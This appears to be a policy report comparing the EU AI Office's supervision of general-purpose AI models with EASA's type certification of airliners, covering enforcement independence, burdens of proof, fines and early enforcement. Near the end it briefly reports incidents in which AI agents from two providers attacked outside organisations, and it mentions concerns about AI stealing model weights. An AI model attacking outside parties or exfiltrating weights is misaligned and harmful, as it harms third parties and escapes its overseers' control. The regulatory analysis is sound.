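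Those negotiations also covered discretion over enforcement. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that one Council draft would have required the AI Office to open proceedings over certain AI systems whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The next draft allowed it to investigate but did not require it to. Discretion lets a small office concentrate on important cases, but also makes it easier to avoid politically awkward ones.

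The evidence of influence on actual cases comes from other digital laws. Zenner and Koomen say that after US tariff threats in 2025, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers. They also say that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine over Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. More than thirty civil society organisations called this a capitulation to US pressure. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) mentions media reports that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google because he feared it would damage a trade truce with the US.

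These accounts are specific and consistent with each other, but they rest largely on press reports and critics' interpretations. The Commission still acted against US companies in the same period. It took the decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025, and that December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. In January 2026 it opened another investigation into X, over sexualised images from the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A Euronews headline also reports an €890 million fine on Google "despite looming new US tariffs". Trade pressure seems to have affected the timing of some decisions, but it has not stopped the Commission from taking them.

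For general-purpose AI models, there is only suspicion so far. Bruegel wrote in March 2026 that there was no evidence of incorrect enforcement under the AI Act or the two platform laws. The Commission's powers over model providers began only in August, and four months is too short a period to reveal a pattern. Bruegel adds that evidence may remain scarce because outsiders cannot easily prove that the Commission should have opened a case when only the Commission and the company have the necessary information.

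A shortage of staff is a more ordinary explanation for the slow start than trade pressure. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called the AI Office "massively understaffed", with only about 30 people working on the Act's implementation. The European Commission describes the year before August 2026 as one of useful cooperation, in which providers gave the Office information and held technical dialogues with it to improve their handling of systemic risks. It also says that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice. Cooperation of this kind is a reasonable use of a year without enforcement powers, although the Commission's account fits poorly with the official's complaint in March about the larger providers. Understaffing can also be political, since someone decides how many posts the Office gets, but it would slow cases against European and American companies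 alike.

### Would an agency decide better?

Even if the Commission's other interests distort its decisions, an agency might not do better. Bruegel supports the case for an agency with a simple game-theory model. The EU chooses whether to enforce its digital rules against US companies, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. Enforcement gives the EU a benefit B and costs the US a loss L. Tariffs start a trade war, which costs the EU D(EU) and the US D(US), and D(EU) is larger than B. Each cell lists the EU's result first.

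| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | B − D(EU), −L − D(US) | B, −L |
| EU does not enforce | −D(EU), −D(US) | 0, 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces and the US does not impose tariffs, because each does better that way whatever the other does. If the US credibly threatens tariffs whenever the EU enforces, the EU gets B − D(EU), which is negative, by enforcing and zero by not enforcing, so it stops. But if an independent agency enforces regardless, the option of not enforcing (the bottom row) disappears. Tariffs would then only add D(US) to the American loss, so the US has no reason to impose them. By this reasoning, a commissioner's political weight is a disadvantage, because foreign governments threaten people who can give way.

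The model assumes that the EU cannot give way. An agency could hold firm on a case, but the Commission could still propose relaxing the law, and the US could use threats to push for that. Independence does not prevent threats either. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened the UK after Ofcom, the country's independent communications regulator, began investigating X. Bruegel expects such threats to be empty in the long run, but if the US did impose tariffs, they would cost the EU money in the meantime.

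Research on existing regulators moderately supports separation. Bruegel cites Koop and Hanretty (2018), who studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Other studies found no such benefit where governments granted independence on paper but kept some control in practice. An AI agency whose budget and senior appointments depended on the Commission might therefore benefit less from its legal independence.

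Novelli and colleagues think an agency could be more effective than the present arrangement and freer from the Commission's political agenda. But they warn that it might become isolated from other EU institutions, or limit its workload by dealing only with "pure AI" and ignoring AI inside other products. It might also pursue policies that conflict with the Commission's, which they call "agency drift". They propose keeping overlapping expertise inside the Commission to counter these risks, which would be expensive when both bodies need the same scarce specialists. They also note that most EU agencies stay close to their "parent" department. That makes drift less likely, but it is also a reason not to expect too much independence. They prefer a hybrid, with some AI tasks in a Commission department and others in one or more agencies.

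Bruegel is more cautious about the AI Act than its model might suggest. It would start with an agency for the Digital Services Act, because AI law is still changing and the Commission needs people with enforcement experience to help draft it. The amendments of July 2026, four months after the brief appeared, support its view that the law is still changing. Zenner and Koomen reply that the law will be more settled by the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. They propose converting an existing body that manages EU funding programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency. They also doubt the benefits of keeping everything in the Commission, because they say the AI Office and the teams for the two platform laws have struggled to coordinate there on shared problems such as deepfakes.

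Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, revisits whether the EU needs a stronger agency now that it has the AI Office. Pavlidis considers how such an agency could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and foster international cooperation, and argues that it would also serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty. These are mostly arguments for a stronger regulator, not a more independent one. More staff and a clearer mandate could bring some of the same benefits inside the Commission. The appeal to sovereignty even works against independence, since an agency tasked with reducing Europe's reliance on foreign technology would have a competing mission.

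Zenner and Koomen point to two reviews that the AI Act already requires. By August 2028 the Commission must assess the AI Office's powers and resources, and a year later it must consider whether a separate agency could fix any weaknesses in enforcement. The Commission will therefore have to judge whether to give up some of its powers. Zenner and Koomen observe that it has so far been unwilling to transfer these to independent bodies.

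## Type certification: how EASA approves an aircraft design

EASA's strongest power is to refuse a type certificate. A manufacturer can build and test-fly a new airliner without one, but no airline can put the aircraft into service until it is certified. Under Article 11 of the Basic Regulation, EASA issues the certificate once the applicant "has demonstrated" that the design meets the requirements and has no unsafe feature, so the agency can refuse a design without proving that it is dangerous.

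The detailed procedure is in Part 21, an annex to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012*. For a large aircraft, the process usually takes five to seven years, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*. The manufacturer does most of the work, and EASA checks a selected part of it.

### The application

EASA assesses the company as well as the aircraft. Anyone who wants a large aeroplane certified needs a design organisation approval, which EASA grants to companies with suitable procedures, staff and resources. EASA's *21.A.11 Scope* allows a company to apply for a type certificate while still seeking this approval, but requires it to have the approval before EASA certifies the design.

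Designers of light aircraft have simpler options. For example, the designer of a two-seat aeroplane of up to 1,200 kg without a jet engine can declare that the design complies instead of obtaining a certificate.

An application for an airliner describes the aircraft, its intended use and the kinds of operation it will perform. EASA's *Certification Process for TC, RTC, STC, Changes, Repairs, ETSO Authorizations* (2025), an instruction for the agency's staff, sets out the next steps. EASA appoints a project manager and a team of specialists in areas such as structures, systems and flight testing. The company presents the design to the whole team and points out new technology, unusual uses of existing technology and any features that experience has shown could be unsafe. The specialists then hold their own meetings with the company's engineers. EASA therefore hears about likely problems years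 before the aircraft carries passengers, when the company can still change the design fairly cheaply.

### The certification basis and special conditions

EASA next establishes the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. For an airliner, most of these come from CS-25, EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes, which include numerical safety targets for some failures. The version in force on the date of application normally applies, so the company does not have to redesign the aircraft whenever EASA revises its specifications.

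This protection lasts five years for large aeroplanes and helicopters and three years for other products. Suppose a company applies in January 2027 and later finds it cannot finish before January 2034. It can ask for an extension, but it must then meet the specifications in force on a date no earlier than January 2029, which may be stricter than the ones it started with.

EASA can accept a design that cannot literally meet a specification if other features make the aircraft equally safe. Where the specifications do not adequately cover a product, EASA must write additional requirements, called special conditions. According to EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, it does so if the product has novel or unusual features, if its intended use is unconventional, or if experience with similar products has shown that they can become unsafe.

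The Airbus A321XLR, a long-range version of the A321neo, needed special conditions because CS-25 did not fully cover its new fuel tank inside the lower rear fuselage. EASA's conditions dealt with crash safety, fire safety and the protection of the people on board. For example, Airbus had to reduce the risk of fire enough for passengers and crew to evacuate safely after an accident.

Special conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing specifications. EASA can therefore assess even an unfamiliar design by comparison, for example by asking whether a new type of tank protects passengers as well as a conventional one. This would be much harder for a product with no established predecessors.

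EASA can reopen the certification basis at any time before approval. It might do so because the company has changed the design, a test has exposed a weakness, or a similar aircraft has developed a problem in service. The company therefore has some certainty about the requirements, but they may still change.

### Means of compliance

The company also proposes a means of compliance for each requirement and needs EASA to accept it. EASA's *Aircraft certification* mentions analyses, simulations, flight tests and ground tests, such as tests of the structure's resistance to bird strikes and fatigue. Agreeing on these methods early reduces the risk of an expensive dispute at the end and makes it harder for a company to choose a favourable test after seeing the results.

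The certification programme collects these agreements and divides the work into groups of related tests and documents. For each group, the company assesses the risk that its evidence contains an undetected error and proposes how much of that evidence EASA should check.

### How EASA decides what to check

EASA calls the extent of its own checking its "level of involvement". This depends on how likely the company is to have failed to meet a requirement without noticing, and on how serious the consequences could be. To judge the likelihood, EASA considers whether the work is novel or complex and how well the company has performed in the past. Technology that is new to the company counts as novel even if its competitors have used it for years. Replacing a physical test with a simulation can also count as novel.

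The work is critical if, for example, a failure of the part concerned could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic situation for the aircraft. Combining EASA's two scoring tables gives the following risk classes, with the class for critical work first and the class for non-critical work second:

| Company's past performance | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
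| High | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Medium | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
| Low or unknown | 3 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |

In class 1, EASA does not verify the evidence. In class 2, it typically reviews a small part of the data and witnesses few tests or none. In class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and attends some tests. In class 4, it also interprets test results in detail and attends many tests. Whatever the class, EASA examines a few items, such as new airworthiness limitations, which include mandatory inspection intervals for parts of the structure.

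EASA makes the final decision on its level of involvement, and the company cannot appeal it. Under the work instruction, staff explain their reasons but should not keep arguing about the decision during the project.

As the first cell of the table shows, EASA may leave even critical work unchecked if the work is routine and the company has a high rating. EASA justifies this by saying that an approved design organisation has already carried out a "complete, independent compliance verification". "Independent" here means that the person who checks the evidence did not produce it, although both people can work for the manufacturer.

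EASA therefore puts much of its effort into supervising the company's checkers. It audits design organisations and samples their project files, and its specialists rate each organisation's performance after every project. This is probably the only practical way for an agency with limited staff to oversee a product as complicated as an airliner, but it works only if the ratings are accurate. The ratings normally cover the previous 12 months, so EASA might be slow to notice that a company with a good record has recently become careless.

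### Tests and the decision

Before each certification test, the company must confirm that the test article matches the proposed design closely enough and that the measuring equipment is suitable and correctly calibrated. EASA can examine any compliance data and can witness or carry out any test, even on work it had not planned to check. If the design changes after a test, the company must show that the results are still valid or repeat the test. The company must also report significant failures and other unexpected difficulties, and EASA may increase its checks in response.

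An airliner also has to complete a series of flights that resemble normal service. Part 21 requires at least 300 hours of these flights if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine and at least 150 hours otherwise.

Certifying the A321XLR took 900 flight hours on three test aircraft, more than 400 joint meetings between EASA and Airbus experts, and more than 500 certification documents. EASA treated the aircraft as a major change to the A321neo, so a completely new airliner would presumably need more work. The figures come from EASA's description for the general public, which does not separate the agency's effort from Airbus's.

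The final phase usually begins about six months before the planned approval. EASA's staff can sort the remaining problems into three categories. Category A problems are failures to meet the certification basis, and EASA cannot issue a certificate while any remain. The company can fix the problem or restrict how airlines may use the aircraft so that the aircraft fully complies. EASA can also formally accept a deviation or an equally safe alternative. Less serious problems can wait until after certification, with an agreed plan for resolving them.

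The company then declares that it has demonstrated compliance and that it knows of no feature that could make the aircraft unsafe for its intended uses. The second statement is necessary because the requirements may be incomplete. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that safety problems can occur in service even when an aircraft fully complies.

Once the specialists confirm they are satisfied, EASA can issue the certificate, which has no expiry date. It includes the design, the operating limitations and the instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy, so EASA approves the aircraft only for particular uses and conditions. An aircraft that cannot meet all the essential requirements may receive a restricted certificate for a special purpose. Examples include the Airbus Beluga, which carries outsized cargo, and certain crop-spraying aircraft.

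### Changes to an approved design

A type certificate covers one defined design, so later changes need approval too. A minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or noise. All other changes are major, and the threshold can be low. Under the international noise rules that EASA applies, an aeroplane modification normally counts as major if it raises any certified noise level by more than 0.10 decibels. A company cannot classify a change as minor just because the change is simple or the company has a very good record.

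EASA can give approved design organisations the right to approve minor changes themselves, so they often do not have to apply to EASA for these. Some can also approve major changes that closely follow a method EASA has already accepted. They do this without applying to EASA and keep the evidence on file for its inspections. The Basic Regulation allows for rules under which a company could issue its own type certificate, but under Part 21 EASA still issues them.

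A company that does not hold the aircraft's type certificate needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change, such as converting the aircraft for cargo. If a change is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete new investigation, the company must apply for a new type certificate. Manufacturers have a reason to develop new versions of old designs because they can reuse many of the existing approvals.

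### Designs certified abroad

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing first. EASA then validates the FAA's certificate under an agreement between the EU and the US, without repeating the whole process. EASA has similar arrangements with Canada and Brazil, and the authorities of all three countries validate EASA's certificates for European aircraft in return.

In a validation, EASA usually leaves verification of the manufacturer's evidence to the foreign authority. EASA uses the same risk-based principle as for European designs to select items to examine itself, and lists them in a work plan. The two authorities are typically in contact during the original certification, so EASA can raise concerns before the design is final. Without a bilateral agreement, the foreign manufacturer has to go through Part 21 with EASA.

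Validation saves both authorities much duplicate work, but it makes EASA depend on a foreign regulator as well as on the manufacturer. That reliance came under severe strain after the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Mutual recognition also requires the authorities to certify products in broadly similar ways.

### Control after approval

The manufacturer keeps its responsibilities for as long as it holds the certificate. If it finds that an occurrence may point to an unsafe condition, it must normally report this within 72 hours under EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*. For large aeroplanes, it must also update its programme against fatigue cracks and other structural damage throughout the aircraft's operational life. It can transfer the certificate only to a company able to take over these duties.

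When an aircraft type has a dangerous defect, EASA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to take action on the aircraft. EASA must issue one if it determines that a defect has made an aircraft unsafe and that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others. Damage to a single aircraft from a careless repair would not normally meet this test. A directive can require airlines to inspect or replace a part, restrict how they fly the aircraft, or stop flying it.

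The manufacturer first proposes a solution and sends EASA its data. According to EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?*, the agency reviews the data, may ask for changes and issues the directive once the appropriate action is agreed. Maintenance and production companies must also report problems, so EASA does not rely entirely on the manufacturer to find them.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directives* explains that the agency publishes a draft directive for comments from airlines and others unless the danger requires immediate action. The agency answers the comments in a public document. An operator can ask EASA to approve a different way of dealing with the defect, but the agency does not publish these approvals. For aircraft it has validated, EASA can adopt directives from the authority that first certified the design. EASA's *Safety Publications (SP) Tool* lists the directives that apply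 in its member states, including foreign ones.

EASA can also act against urgent safety problems that do not come from a particular design. Under Article 76 of the Basic Regulation, it can order corrective action from the companies and people it supervises directly. For those under national supervision, it sets safety objectives and recommends measures. The national authorities must then tell EASA what they have done.

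EASA can also take the more drastic step of suspending or revoking the type certificate, which remains valid only while the holder complies with Part 21. But revocation affects every airline that flies the type, including those that have maintained their aircraft properly, and it does not fix the defect. EASA would be unlikely to revoke a widely used airliner's certificate just because the manufacturer had filed some reports late. A directive can deal with the defect and lets airlines resume normal flights once they have corrected it.

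### Advantages of licensing for the regulator

EASA's main advantage is that doubt counts against the applicant. If the evidence on a new fuel tank is inconclusive, EASA does not certify the aircraft. But once the aircraft is in service, EASA must establish that an unsafe condition exists before it can issue a directive. Its position is therefore strongest just before approval, when it can ask for another test without proving that the design is dangerous.

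Years of contact with the company's engineers also help EASA respond when a part fails in service, because the agency already has the design data and a record of the assumptions behind the approval. A regulator that first sees a product after its release has to collect this information during the emergency.

The risk of delay also gives EASA influence. By the final phase, the manufacturer has spent heavily on an aircraft it cannot yet deliver, so it has a strong incentive to answer the agency's questions quickly.

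But the cost of delay also puts pressure on EASA. The work instruction describes the final months as a time when the workload is heavy and unexpected problems often appear. Under it, staff should keep the applicant's deadlines in mind but stay focused on safety. A specialist who finds a serious problem two weeks before the planned approval may have to hold up a project worth billions of euros, which is difficult even with the legal power to refuse approval.

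### Costs of licensing

The most obvious drawback of type certification is that it takes five to seven years. That is tolerable for an airliner that will stay in service for decades, but it would outlast several generations of AI models. The delay can also reduce safety, because passengers have to wait for improvements and manufacturers may prefer to modify an older design. EASA shortens the delay by offering advice before an application and by letting approved companies handle many changes themselves, though the second measure saves time partly because EASA gives up direct control.

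EASA also depends on the applicant's data. Its right to see all compliance data and attend any test is a strong safeguard, but its specialists still have to know which data and tests to check. A company may also run development tests to improve a design rather than prove compliance. These do not have to follow the rules for certification tests, so EASA may not learn about every failure in them. The company's final declaration that it knows of no unsafe feature partly makes up for this, if the company is honest and has understood its own results.

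Licensing also favours established companies, as the table of risk classes shows. Suppose two manufacturers submit the same critical component, which is neither novel nor complex. One has a high performance rating, so the work falls into class 1 and EASA does not verify it. The other has never certified an aircraft, so its performance is "unknown" and the work falls into class 3. EASA will probably review a large amount of the newcomer's data and attend some of its tests. The newcomer is also more likely to use technology that counts as novel for that company, which can raise the class further.

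This difference in treatment is reasonable for safety, because EASA has less evidence that the newcomer can find its own mistakes. But it makes entering the market more expensive, and the newcomer must also pay to build an approved design organisation before its first sale. An established manufacturer can spread that cost over many aircraft types and decades of modifications, while a start-up has to recover it from a single design.

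## How the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models

A provider can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without anyone's approval, because the AI Act has no equivalent of a type certificate for models. The Act places duties on providers, some of which apply long before release, and the Commission can investigate and fine a provider that neglects them. The AI Office can therefore learn a good deal about a model before its release, but it cannot delay the release simply because it has doubts.

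Suppose a US company that has signed the Code of Practice plans a flagship model. Training will take about 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, five times the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

### Notification and documentation

The Act requires the company to notify the AI Office without delay, and no later than two weeks after it knows that the model will reach the threshold. According to a recital, training on this scale takes so much planning that a company can know this before training ends. The Commission should therefore hear about the model well before release. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

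The nearest EASA equivalent to a notification is the application for a type certificate, which starts years of joint work on requirements and tests. After a notification, the Commission must include the model in a public list of models with systemic risk, but it does not have to examine the model.

The company also has to document how it designed, trained and tested the model. It must provide this documentation when the AI Office asks, so the Office does not automatically see it before release. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers must also inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. A company from outside the EU needs a representative in the EU.

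The closest parallel in aviation to how EU law treats the most powerful AI models is the declaration that the designer of a light two-seat aeroplane can make instead of obtaining a certificate.

Because the model may pose systemic risk, the company has four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
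- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders

The Act describes these duties in a few lines. The detail is in the Code of Practice.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

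Under the safety chapter, the company must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and give the AI Office access to it within five working days of finalising it. The framework is the company's general policy on systemic risk. It sets out tiers of risk, the level of risk the company will accept, and the points during development at which the company will run lighter extra tests. The company may continue developing the model, or release it, only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

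EASA's approval of design organisations is the nearest equivalent, because it also covers a company's procedures rather than a single product. But EASA can refuse that approval, while the AI Office cannot formally approve or reject a framework. The AI company also sets its own limit for acceptable risk, whereas EASA sets the certification basis for an aircraft.

Before release, the company applies the framework to the new model and writes a model report that describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office should receive the report by the release date. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later, so the Office might receive the complete justification three weeks after release.

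An aircraft manufacturer also declares at the end of certification that it has shown compliance, but EASA issues the certificate only after it is satisfied that the aircraft complies. The AI Office does not have to respond to a model report, and a lack of response does not mean it has approved the model.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has harmonised standards for models, which are technical standards that the Commission has requested and recognised. Unlike the Code, such a standard would give providers that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. Providers that do not sign the Code have the same duties under the Act and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they meet them. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

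The Code works much like EASA's acceptable means of compliance, which are also formally optional. However, a manufacturer that prefers another method needs EASA to accept it during certification, whereas an AI company can use its own method, release the model and defend the method only if the Commission asks.

Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code, and calls Meta the most prominent large provider that has not signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more, and providers that have not signed can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions.

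### After release

The company decides when to release its model, and the AI Office continues to supervise the model for as long as it is on the market. The company must keep its documentation current, continue to assess risks, and update the model report when its reasons for considering the model safe change materially.

The rules for updates also differ from those in aviation. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for every major change to a certified design, either from EASA or under a privilege EASA has granted, while an AI company can retrain its model to use new tools and release it the same day without approval. The European Commission treats all stages of a model's development as the same model, so an update may not require a new notification, though the company has to reassess the risks itself.

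### Requests for information and access

The Commission's formal powers begin with requests for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act, as amended, lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

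EASA can likewise examine any of a manufacturer's compliance data, but it has less need to threaten fines.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. It must consult the AI Board first. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

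The implementing regulation of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, spells out this power in much more detail. Access can include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also need to inspect and change the system's internal state while interacting with it. Their access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also set minimum technical standards, such as response times, so that the company cannot obstruct the tests with a slow connection.

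The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, since the provider could otherwise see their questions and adjust the model to them. When it appoints experts, the Commission considers any contract they had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the provider under evaluation can raise reasoned objections to their independence.

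EASA's equivalent power is the right to witness or carry out any test on an aircraft. Unlike the AI Office, EASA does not have to find the manufacturer's documents insufficient first, and it usually attends tests before approval, when the manufacturer is waiting for a decision. Aviation inspectors also have less reason to hide what they are checking, because a manufacturer cannot quickly redesign an airliner to pass a test. The AI Office still has extensive formal powers of access.

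### Measures and commitments

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act does not expressly set this condition for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

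EASA's nearest equivalent to an order to reduce a risk is an airworthiness directive, and its nearest equivalent to an order to withdraw a model is revoking a type certificate. But a directive requires action on every aircraft of the affected design, whoever operates it, whereas an order under Article 93 binds the provider. If the provider has published the model's weights, other people can continue to run their own copies.

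The company might offer to fix the problem before the Commission orders anything, for example by blocking certain biological questions and letting outside experts test the block. The Commission can make such commitments legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

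EASA has no exact equivalent to binding commitments. It can accept a manufacturer's plan for fixing less serious problems after certification, but the manufacturer must resolve any failure to meet the certification basis before EASA issues the certificate. Binding commitments allow a quick practical solution, but because the company never has to admit a breach, the AI Office may build up little case law on what the Act requires.

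### What a fine could cost

The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken its duties, withheld information or access, or ignored an order under Article 93. Article 101 caps the fine for any of these breaches at 3% of turnover or €15 million, although Lawfare gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $402.8 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be:

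0.03 × $402.8 billion ≈ $12.1 billion

That is roughly €10.7 billion at the average exchange rate for 2025. The fixed amount of €15 million sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, where it exceeds 3% of turnover. The Act uses turnover from the financial year before the decision, so a long investigation can raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company.

Fines are more central to AI supervision than to aviation safety because the AI Office has no certificate to withhold.

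### Who has to prove what

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince EASA that its design is safe. An AI company has to assess its model and document the result, but the Commission must prove a breach before fining the company.

| Question | General-purpose AI model | Airliner design |
|---|---|---|
| Can the product enter the market? | The provider decides | The manufacturer must convince EASA |
| Do the strictest duties apply? | Above 10^25 operations, the provider must rebut a presumption | EASA fixes the certification basis |
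| Has the company met its duties? | The provider supplies documents, and the Commission must establish a breach | The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance |
| Is a product already in use too dangerous? | The Commission must justify an order | EASA must establish an unsafe condition |

The two regimes therefore differ most before release. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company can still release the model if its own framework allows this, and the Commission would then have to show that the company had broken the law. EASA would treat similar doubt about an aircraft as a reason to withhold the certificate.

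The Commission's task is made easier because it does not always have to prove that the model is dangerous. Inadequate assessment is itself a breach, so the Commission could show that the company skipped a necessary test or ignored an obvious risk. To do that, the Office has to know what happened inside the company. The signatories of an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complain that the most demanding duties rest on "providers' self-declarations". They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. That would be useful even without licensing, since a regulator cannot prove that a report is misleading by reading the report alone.

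### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, which is consistent with the Commission's own account. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, Commissioner Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date of 1 September, in TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), is that of a press briefing where the Commission confirmed that requests were already under way.

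It is less clear how many companies received each set of questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv reports more than 30 companies for the copyright questions alone, and says Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The most likely interpretation is that most of the 30 or so companies had to explain their copyright and transparency practices, and a smaller group also had to explain their safety practices.

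The Commission did not name the recipients in August. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers it was already in close dialogue with. On safety, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. On copyright, it contacted companies that had not published the required training summary or had not answered informal questions.

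The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it can be fined for not answering only after the Commission follows up with a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission repeats an unanswered request before fining the company for not replying. The first letters were therefore a fairly mild use of the power, although Mätzler says they were not as simple as the title suggests.

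The Commission's tone soon sharpened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents attacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

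The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, names both companies and mentions that the panel contributed questions after 9 October. Uuk also describes a request for more information in November. The Commission has therefore probably questioned each company about the incidents at least twice.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It had announced no evaluation, order or fine against either company.

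This is a reasonably quick start. The Digital Services Act's duties took effect for large platforms in August 2023. Lawfare notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X in December 2025. On a similar timetable, the first AI Act fine would come in late 2028, by which time the companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

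### AI systems and the Digital Services Act

The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made this power exclusive, with some exceptions, and extended it to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. It also gave the Office supervision of AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission argued that the change would reduce fragmented supervision of companies that develop both models and systems.

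OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, so the AI Office now supervises both. The Office checks, for example, whether ChatGPT tells users that they are dealing with a machine. If a Dutch travel company builds an assistant on the same GPT model, the Office supervises the model while a Dutch authority supervises the assistant.

EASA is responsible for both the engine and the aircraft, even when different companies design them. The AI Office's responsibility for a system depends partly on who developed its model. If a company replaces its own model in a product with a competitor's, supervision of the product could therefore pass to a national authority, even if users notice no difference.

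The AI Office is also in the same department as the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025.

Designation adds several duties that the AI Act does not impose on model providers in the same form. The company must pay for an independent audit every year, give qualified researchers access to data, and assess risks before it introduces features likely to affect those risks critically. The Commission can inspect its premises and fine it up to 6% of turnover. One department could therefore examine ChatGPT's model under the AI Act and its search service under the Digital Services Act.

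The proximity is useful because DSA officials have already handled cases against large technology companies and know how to draft requests, protect business secrets and defend a decision in court. They may also be the first to spot a problem. For example, a surge of harmful answers in ChatGPT's search results might point to a weakness in the model that affects other products. If the AI Office were a separate agency, the two bodies would need an agreement to share what they learn, and each might ask the company for the same documents.

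The Commission can also use the DSA when the AI Act does not yet apply. It opened its DSA investigation into sexualised images from Grok in January 2026, just over six months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules for models.

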